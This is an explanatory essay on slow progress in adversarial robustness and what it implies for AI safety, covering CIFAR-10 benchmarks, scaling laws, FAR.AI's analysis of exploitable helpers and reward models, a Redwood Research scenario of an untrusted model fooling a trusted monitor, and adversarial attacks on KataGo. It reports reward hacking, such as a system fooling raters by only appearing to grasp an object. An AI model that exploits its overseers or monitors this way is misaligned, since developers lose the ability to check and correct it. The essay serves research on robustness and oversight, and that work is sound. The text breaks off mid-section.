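# Slow progress in adversarial robustness as an argument in AI safety

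## What clean and robust accuracy measure, and how far each has risen

The best image classifiers correctly label about 99.5% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When an adversary can first alter each picture slightly, usually without changing what a person sees in it, the best accuracy on the main public leaderboard is about 75%.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep giving right answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10 holds thumbnail photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and cat, with 10,000 of them for testing. ImageNet, the other common dataset, has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Some AI safety researchers read the gap between 99.5% and 75% as a warning about AI systems in general.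 How much the gap shows depends on what the two percentages measure, which differs more than it appears to.

### Adversarial examples, threat models and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. A neural network gives each possible label a score, and anyone with a copy of the network can compute whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value in a picture would reduce the correct label's score. When thousands of values are shifted in the direction that reduces it, the small effects add up to a different answer, though no single shift is large enough to see.

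Robust accuracy depends on what the attacker can do, so every measurement starts from a threat model, which specifies the attacker's knowledge, resources and allowed changes. The usual threat model for CIFAR-10 gives the attacker full knowledge of the network and lets them change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 of 255 steps. Papers write this limit as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the list of changes and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest one. On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255.

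Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, give the definition in a form that comes to this, for n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

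$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\right]$$

Here f(x)_c is the network's score for label c, ε is the limit, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The statement must hold for every alteration within the limit, so one successful alteration removes an image from the count. This makes robust accuracy a worst-case figure, while clean accuracy is an average over ordinary pictures.

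The main defence is adversarial training: training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. For each batch of training images, the software first attacks the network in its current state. It computes the harmful direction for each colour value, takes a small step that way, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats, typically ten times. Then it adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss L, a measure of how wrong the scores are, on the altered images. The procedure is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

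$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step whose inner search is a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, trained one small network, a ResNet-18, both ways on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at a range of limits:

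| Largest change per colour value | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.12% |
| 16/255 | not tested | 11.97% |

An undefended network is close to useless against pixel changes of two steps in 255. With adversarial training, this network correctly classifies about half the images under attack at the standard limit, but its clean accuracy falls by ten points. The right-hand column shows that doubling the limit lowers robust accuracy from 49% to 12%, so a robust accuracy figure means very little without its threat model.

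### Why published figures are upper bounds

Nobody can compute robust accuracy directly from its definition, because each image has too many permitted alterations to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, and each value has up to 17 options (eight steps down, eight up, or no change). Counting whole steps only, that allows up to about 10^3,780 alterations per image. Evaluators therefore run attacks, which search for an alteration that makes the model misclassify the image. If an attack finds one, the image does not count as robust, but a better search might succeed where an attack has failed. Accuracy under attack is thus always equal to or higher than the true robust accuracy.

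Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss, as adversarial training does; one of them aims at specific wrong labels. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that alters the network's label. The Square Attack tries random square patches and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Because the settings are fixed, the inventor of a defence has less room to test it with a weak attack, deliberately or not.

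Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is the share of images for which a verifier, a program that reasons about all permitted changes at once, can prove that no change fools the model. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that AutoAttack accuracy can never be lower than certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

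The upper bound can be far too high when a defence hides the gradients that most attacks follow, which is called gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that kept 80 to 90% accuracy under a standard gradient attack but could be fully broken. It also cites a 2020 remark by Tramèr and colleagues that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of several models. The better test is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence, and many published defences have failed against such attacks.

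### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The public leaderboard RobustBench, introduced in *RobustBench* (2020), has ranked image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack since its launch. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, Debenedetti and colleagues trace the record from 44% for Madry and colleagues, whose version of adversarial training most later work builds on, to 71% for Peng and colleagues in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024, and Amini and colleagues modified that network the same year to reach 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, still lists the modified network as the most robust.

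That top figure deserves some suspicion. MeanSparse keeps the trained weights and adds a filter before each activation function, the simple non-linear step between a network's layers. The filter replaces any internal value close to its average over the training set with that average. The reasoning is that small variations around the average carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. However, the gradient is zero wherever the filter makes this replacement, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter masks gradients. In their tests on the ResNet-18, the filter at a moderate setting still raised accuracy under the Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. Under their adaptive attack, which steers its changes away from values the filter would block, accuracy was 53.56% with the filter at that setting and 51.56% without it.

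Both results favour the defence, but its inventors wrote the adaptive attack themselves and did not run it on the record network. This gap matters little because Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% without such a filter in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper.

By Bunzel's count, the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.57% in 2018 to 99.37% in 2019 and has stood at 99.5% since 2020. The robust record has risen far more, by 31 points against 6, but clean accuracy had only 6.43 points left to gain in 2018, so error rates are a fairer comparison. Robust error, the share of pictures the best robust classifier gets wrong under attack, fell from 56% to about 25%, a factor of 2.3, while clean error fell from 6.4% to 0.5%, a factor of 13.

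The factor of 13 is probably too high. Bunzel's yearly bests for CIFAR-10 come from a trimmed list of about twenty entries, so a single entry can change a year's best, and the same paper lists a 2016 network with 96.0% clean accuracy. If clean error in 2018 was 4% or less, it has since fallen by a factor of eight at most, which is still over three times the improvement in robust error.

The best clean accuracy on ImageNet has been 91.0% since 2022, and the leaderboard's top robust accuracy is 62.12%, again with MeanSparse. Robust error is therefore about four times clean error, compared with about fifty times on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 ratio is so large partly because clean accuracy there is already close to 100%.

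Robust models are also less accurate on clean images, so the 99.5% and the 75% come from different networks. The CIFAR-10 leader classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. The ImageNet leader classifies 78.8% correctly, 12.2 points below. Across all the robust models on the leaderboard, Bunzel finds average gaps of 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 on ImageNet, though some of that reflects older or weaker designs. The gaps shrink to 7.6 and 8.5 points when robust models are compared with ordinary models of the same or the nearest available architecture. Theorists disagree about whether the trade-off is inherent or results from how the field trains its models and defines robustness.

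### Slow progress, and what more computing power buys

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 27 points in about six years to 2023 and by another 4 in the year after, so progress had hardly slowed up to 2024. "Slow progress" describes this record better than "plateau", though even that may slightly overstate the gains. The leading models train on many millions of synthetic images, and *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that using as little as 1% of them, chosen for their similarity to the test images, can give robustness comparable to using the full set. Some of the gain may therefore come from the training images' similarity to this particular test set.

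Training robust networks takes so much data because resistance to attack carries over to new images much less well than ordinary recognition does. When Amini and colleagues attacked an earlier leading network, it still correctly classified 93% of the images it had trained on, so networks can evidently learn to resist these attacks, but it correctly classified only 74% of test images.

Would more computing power close the gap? Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, using more than ten thousand hours of processor time. They varied the network size (36 to 266 million parameters), the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training, and whether a million synthetic images were available. They sorted the runs into 19 bins by computation, took the best model from each bin and fitted a curve:

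$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times (\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise a model from 60% to roughly 61.4%. The researchers note that ordinary training shows much higher growth rates, but they rely on earlier work for that comparison and did not train a matching set of ordinary models.

The exponent should be interpreted narrowly, because the curve describes the return on using more compute within a narrow family of recipes. Their best model reached only 60.14%, and their reconstruction of one published recipe reached 59.92%, compared with 63.58% in the original paper. They also saw better returns with synthetic data, but had comparatively little of it. A year later, much larger synthetic datasets helped Bartoldson and colleagues reach 73.71%.

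Bartoldson and colleagues modelled the data as well. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on as many as 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. With perfect synthetic images, one of their fitted laws reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they fitted. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E stays whatever one spends.

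The fit indicated that earlier record-holders had used networks too large for their data, and a network with 79 million parameters did beat one with 267 million by about a point on the same training budget. Extrapolating the fit, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors by the paper's estimate. The paper's own record run took over 10^21, so gaining the last 16 or so points would take up to a billion times as much computation. The details of such a long extrapolation are unreliable, and a better training method would change the curve, but simply scaling up the methods of 2024 looks hopeless on CIFAR-10.

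### The right target, and the missing entries

The fitted law also levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. This raises the objection that 100% may be the wrong target when comparing robust accuracy with clean accuracy. Robust accuracy assumes that the original label stays correct after every permitted change, but this is sometimes false for changes of up to 8/255 on a thumbnail.

Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the record network. Assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. The attack had turned some of them into a blur. In 39% of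 the invalid images, it had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

The objection is sound. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. With or without those images, the network trails humans by about 17 points, compared with the 26 points suggested by a target of 100%. Roughly a third of the apparent gap is therefore an artefact of the test. The 17-point estimate is itself uncertain, because the raters were few and were insiders, and the attack targeted the network. Nobody searched for the alterations that would best fool people, so the human figure is not a true robust accuracy.

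The curve's recent flatness may also reflect a lack of new entries rather than a lack of progress, since the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, as Bunzel notes. Its ImageNet leaderboard is out of date. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, nine points above the leaderboard's best, with 83.9% clean accuracy. They limited the compute needed by training first on shrunken images with weak attacks and only briefly on full-size images with stronger ones, but still used about twelve times the compute of the previous record. They saw no sign of saturation. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, have since reported 71.54%.

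These results are evidence against any general claim that scale does nothing for robustness, though the gains are modest for the resources used. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* surveyed 36 vision models and also found a modest gain, with ten times the data lowering the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average. It used cruder attacks, such as random noise and masks, so the figure is only loosely comparable.

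Research on CIFAR-10 continues, but much of it is not aimed at the record. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, as an advance in low-compute training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares add-on defences on a mid-sized network, with scores also near 50%. Such work holds the network fixed to compare methods, so it could not beat a record that depends on network size and data. The lack of improvement in the record since 2024 is therefore poor evidence that serious effort has failed. Better evidence comes from 2018 to 2024, when researchers placed 98 models on this leaderboard track and the best robust error fell by a little more than half.

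## Why slow robustness progress is taken as a safety warning

A classifier that mistakes an altered picture of a cat for an airplane does little harm by itself. Safety researchers care about such mistakes because image classification is a field where people have tracked capability and robustness side by side for years. They see the gap between the two as a warning about more powerful systems, and their argument has four steps:

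1. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, as their scores on ordinary benchmarks show.
2. Robustness is improving slowly, and greater capability does not bring it about.
3. The main methods for keeping advanced AI safe rely on learned components, which must give right answers even when another system is searching for their mistakes.
4. These methods may therefore fall behind the systems they are supposed to control.

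The steps come from different authors, and some have much better support than others.

### The forecasting contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of competition problems in mathematics, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and Something Something v2 of video clips to recognise. The fourth benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first year went as follows:

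| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Only the robustness result fell short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

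The table is weak evidence for that conclusion. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the range to which forecasters had given 90% probability, but the robustness result fell inside it. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which makes the robustness result's 3.8-point miss even less surprising. Both large surprises came from language models, while both vision benchmarks finished within four points of their forecasts. Perhaps language models improved faster than expected and computer vision improved roughly as expected, whether or not an attacker was involved. A contest with a single robustness benchmark cannot rule this out. Large companies were also spending heavily on language models and had no comparable reason to spend on recognizing small altered images.

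The MATH result also depended on lucky timing. The 50.3% score came out on the day the forecasts closed, and the previous record was 7% (Steinhardt 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). If the contest had closed a day earlier, the MATH result would have missed its forecast by more than the robustness result did.

Later results strengthen the contrast. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The forecasters had expected 52% on MATH by June 2025, but AI systems nearly reached that level three years early. By 2025 a model had scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a 500-question version of the test, and the best MMLU scores had passed 90%. Both benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, by contrast, did not pass the level forecast for June 2022 until 2023, and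 it was about 75% when the contest period ended. The forecasters were about three years too cautious about mathematics and up to a year and a half too optimistic about robustness.

Harder tests have also saturated. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, appeared in 2023, when models barely beat random guessing. Gleave (2025) reports in *AI in 2025* that the best models scored 90% or more by late 2025, but that leading models still could not withstand determined attackers. In Epoch AI's *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed*, a speaker counts GPQA as a success because it lasted two years. Some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks saturated as soon as OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

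### Whether capability brings robustness

Robustness could lag behind capabilities for an ordinary reason, such as less funding or a later start. The safety warning depends on the stronger claim that making systems more capable does not make them robust.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) make a weaker claim in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They observe that defences are "struggling to keep pace with attacks", but their section on robustness offers no trend line and no comparison with capability. Their advice is mostly about threat models. Most research allows the attacker only small pixel changes, but real attackers have no reason to respect that limit. Someone writing a malicious program only needs it to get past the detector, whether or not it resembles a harmless program. Someone trying to evade a copyright filter can rotate a picture or distort it in a way the filter's designers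 never considered. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want more work on visible alterations and on attacks that the defender cannot know in advance.

This advice makes leaderboard figures harder to use as a warning. A robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255 doesn't measure performance against an attacker who can also rotate the picture, so the real problem may be worse than the figure suggests. But a field could also make slow progress on small pixel changes and faster progress on the attacks that matter in practice.

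Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) explicitly claim that robustness is "barely helped by upstream capabilities", meaning general advances in AI. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, covers many of the same topics with human extinction and similar catastrophes in mind. As evidence, they note that no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple dataset of handwritten digits, and that making models robust by scaling them up was too expensive. They also argue that safety researchers should study image models because attackers can follow gradients through them, which makes attacks on vision unusually strong. Attackers will improve as AI does, so today's strongest attacks give the best preview of what future systems may have to withstand.

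Hendrycks and Woodside also list criticisms of the field, without endorsing all of them. Critics say that researchers concentrate on a few kinds of alteration, that little of what they learn from images seems to carry over to text, and that robust training greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. One critic argues that two sufficiently intelligent systems might collude, in which case the defender's robustness would not matter. Hendrycks and Woodside add that academics rarely study robustness in large systems because they lack the computing power, which may explain part of the lag.

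The claim that advances in capability "barely helped" robustness is defensible if it means that robustness does not arise as a by-product of capability. Ordinary training alone gives almost no protection against small pixel changes, as the undefended ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues showed, and better ordinary accuracy does not fix that. But the methods that improve capability do help once the training aims at robustness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the safety research group FAR.AI, concedes that "capabilities often do improve robustness" and gives pre-training, a first round of training on broad data, as an example. It also cites experiments in which deeper networks gained robust accuracy with little change in clean accuracy, and others in which additional unlabelled images helped robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. The billion-parameter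 ImageNet network of Wang and colleagues fits the same pattern.

Whether those tools work fast enough depends on how the two kinds of accuracy grow with scale. FAR.AI proposed measuring both. If robustness grows more slowly than capability, the gap will widen. If they grow at similar rates, the gap may stay constant, and if robustness grows faster, it should eventually close. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a very flat curve for robust accuracy, which suggests a widening gap, but they did not fit a matching curve for ordinary models.

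For language models, whether safety improves with capability also depends on the test. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues compared safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models, and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. Steinhardt's broader worry, that safety properties in general progress slowly, therefore does not follow from the record on robustness. Anyone who thinks robustness does not improve with capability needs evidence about robustness specifically.

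### Why a small error rate can still be dangerous

Robustness matters for safety because AI systems can be trained to satisfy proxies, which are learned stand-ins for what people want. A common example is a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Developers train the reward model on human ratings, then train a second system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Hendrycks and Woodside imagine a future version in which one AI system encodes human values and another maximises the score the first one gives. If the first system makes exploitable mistakes, the second may find them.

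Average accuracy says little about this danger. Suppose a proxy misjudges one option in 1,000, giving a bad option a higher score than any good one. That is an accuracy of 99.9%, and anyone who tried a few options at random would probably never notice the fault. But a system that searches through n independent options and takes the one with the highest score will choose badly if even one of them is misjudged. With an error rate of p, the probability of that is

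$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Options searched | Probability of meeting an error, with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Raising the proxy's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would give it a near-perfect benchmark score, but a searcher could cancel the gain by examining ten times as many options. To keep the probability of finding a misjudged option below 1% in a search of 5,000, the proxy could misjudge no more than about two options in a million, an error rate about 500 times lower than at 99.9% accuracy.

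The example understates the risk in some ways and overstates it in others. Real options are not independent, and a system that learns from its failures or follows gradients can find mistakes much faster than random search. But many mistakes are harmless. If a proxy underrates a good option, the system only misses that option, and if it slightly overrates a mediocre one, the system makes a mediocre choice. The risk depends on how bad the overrated options are and how hard the second system searches, and a leaderboard for image classifiers measures neither.

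### Helpers that the main system can exploit

FAR.AI's essay applies the same reasoning to safety methods in general. Most proposals use AI helpers to train or check the main system, the one that will act in the world. If the main system can exploit a helper's mistakes, the helper may reward or approve behaviour that people would reject. The FAR.AI essay rates the danger for several kinds of method:

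| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the scores of a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplifying an imitator by letting it put questions to copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
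| Auditing a system with tests or tools that inspect its workings | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The reasons behind these subjective ratings are concrete. Training increases the score that a reward model gives, so one way for the main system to succeed is to fool the reward model. The system needs no plan or bad intention to do this, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Reward models for text have given high scores to gibberish, and developers compensate with a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. Human judges also make exploitable mistakes. In one case, training produced a system that fooled its human raters by only appearing to grasp an object.

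Imitation is safer because it doesn't reward the main system for fooling anyone, but it also limits the system to roughly human performance. Audits are safer than reward models as long as their results aren't used in training. But a developer whose expensive system fails an audit will probably adjust the training and try again. Each new attempt gives the system another chance to pass by exploiting a blind spot in the audit, just as a larger search is more likely to find an error in a proxy.

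FAR.AI estimated a 20% probability that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It gave 45% to a solution afterwards and 35% to no solution ever. By this estimate, there was an 80% chance that the first transformative systems would have exploitable helpers.

The standard for "solved" was fairly low. It required only that nobody could in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, so a system that an attacker could permanently trick into giving away 10% more in a trade would still pass. FAR.AI gave an early solution a low probability mainly because progress over the previous decade had been limited. It thought a later solution more likely because transformative AI would bring automated research and more money for defence. It compared the situation to cryptography,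 where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another until designers produced one that, by 2023, had survived two decades of scrutiny. The 35% reflects the possibility that attacks will always improve as fast as defences, and the fact that people also remain open to manipulation, as cult victims show.

These figures are informed guesses, and the CIFAR-10 record supports them only loosely. Robust accuracy could stay at 75% forever even if no attacker could cause a catastrophe, and a classifier with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 could still fail against a different attack.

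### Low stakes, high stakes and tolerance for faults

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety research group Redwood Research, think FAR.AI's essay focuses on the wrong cases. In their view, robustness matters little when the stakes are low, meaning that no single mistake does much damage and people have time to correct mistakes.

Greenblatt's example is a reward model that developers keep updating. If the main system learns to exploit a flaw, human raters see some of its bad answers and give them low ratings. Developers train the next version of the reward model on those ratings, and the exploit stops working. The reward model may have thousands of other flaws, but it only needs to correctly judge the kinds of answers that the main system currently gives. On this view, poor robustness means developers need more human ratings, but it doesn't make the method fail, and larger models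 have tended to need fewer ratings.

The reply to Greenblatt is that the extra work could be enormous. If each correction fixes only one flaw, people may have to find and rate nearly every possible exploit, so the reward model would save them no work. Adversarial training also corrects a model repeatedly on attacked inputs, and the resulting models are still vulnerable. However, adversarial training aims to protect against every attack within a limit, while a reward model only has to withstand the model currently being trained against it, whose behaviour changes gradually. The wide commercial use of training with reward models suggests that Greenblatt is right about present systems. But his argument depends on people recognising bad answers, which they may not be able to do with more advanced systems, and scalable oversight is meant to address that problem.

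FAR.AI itself also concedes that some adversarial vulnerabilities do little harm. Its essay describes a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination, deducts 10 for a crash, and mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block whenever someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. The worst an attacker could do with this adversarial example is delay the passengers, because the stickers don't make crashing rewarding.

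Shlegeris does think robustness matters when a single failure could be disastrous. His main example is a weaker but trusted model that monitors what a stronger, untrusted model is about to do. If the stronger model has hidden harmful goals, its output might include text that gets the monitor to approve a dangerous action. One such approval could cause harm that can't be corrected later. The stronger model may get very few attempts, though, because a developer who noticed one could shut the system down or train a detector to catch the next. Hendrycks replied that he had come to think robustness was much more achievable for language models than he once had, though he called progress in vision extraordinarily slow. If he is right, slow progress on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to how robust monitors built from language models can be.

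FAR.AI does not conclude that safety must wait for robust models either. It prefers methods that still work when some components fail, partly because many researchers already work on robustness and have made only modest progress. One such method is to keep auditing tools away from the main system, so that it can't query them or learn from their results. Developers can also limit how hard the main system searches, for example by generating a few answers from an imitator and keeping the best. In the proxy example above, choosing among 10 options runs into an error 1% of the time. Another proposal is to return the main system periodically to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest overseer. The overseer then only has to avoid being exploited in the same way twice.

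The essay also recommends using several different kinds of helper, so that one may catch an exploit that another misses. If three helpers each miss an exploit 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 cases, but if they always fail on the same cases, the rate stays at one in ten. Independence is hard to achieve because an input that fools one model often fools others, and a capable system could combine several tricks in a single input. Developers also cannot isolate a helper whose scores the main system needs for training, so the reward models and overseers that FAR.AI rates as most at risk are also the hardest to protect by isolation.

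## Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple attacks

Image classifiers are not far ahead of people at recognising pictures, so their weakness against attackers might only mean that they are not yet good enough. Go can test whether adversarial errors disappear once a system greatly surpasses humans at its task, because the best Go programs surpassed human players years ago. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, the leading open-source program, by two games to one with a two-stone head start. Most observers had expected him to lose even with that advantage, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

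### Why Go should favour robustness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives several reasons to expect Go programs to be robust. An attacker can only make legal moves, which leaves far fewer options than altering a picture does. Resisting an adversary is also part of the task, since every opponent is trying to win, so a program should not have to sacrifice ordinary performance to become robust.

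KataGo's training and design should also help. The program learns by playing against copies of itself, and an idealised form of this self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search follows possible continuations before the program chooses a move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that without search, the best KataGo network of 2022 was about as strong as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than any human.

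### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues attacked that network with an adversarial policy, a game-playing agent trained to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its mistakes. They assumed the adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its weights. KataGo was frozen, so it could not learn from its losses.

The adversary started with random weights and trained by playing against KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network for both sides. At first the adversary would almost always have lost to a superhuman program, so the team began with an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. Later they also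 let KataGo search more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer play. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

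Training a new adversary against the patched version produced a different exploit, the cyclic attack. This took about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's 72% win rate at that level of search comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 points either way. Even at the low end, the adversary would win most games, and it uses just 600 visits per move.

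A better Go player would also beat KataGo, so the adversary's wins reveal a specific weakness in KataGo only if the adversary is otherwise weak. It is weak enough that Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*. That test somewhat favoured Wang, because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of a person's, but other novices also beat it when the team put it on a public Go server.

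### A ring of stones

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group, removing it from the board, by filling all of its liberties. In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which leaves KataGo in a losing position.

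A human player would normally see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. Wu suspects that the network learned to count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works along a chain with two ends, but the total can travel all the way around a ring and be added again, so a ring with five liberties could appear to have ten or fifteen. A correct method would need to track what it had already counted. Training did little to reward such a method, because by Wu's estimate vulnerable rings of this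 size occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea and had some direct evidence for it. In many positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the ring corrected the error even when the rest of the fight stayed the same.

### Other programs, and human attackers

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had never trained against either, and it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. These win rates are low but hard to explain without a shared flaw. By the team's calculation, a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank in the top 250, yet this adversary loses to novices. Wu found that both programs misjudged positions with rings as badly as KataGo did.

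People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that strangers ran on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each, and other players have since used the attack against several more programs. The adversary had therefore found a general strategy that people could understand.

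### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack in progress. This is a mild form of the adversarial training used for image classifiers, and it worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later network with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much compute as before. It won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

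Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own method, with more hand-built positions and over twice as much training on them. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. When KataGo trained, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The third was a new program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, to test whether convolution caused the vulnerability.

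Every defence failed against attackers trained to defeat it:

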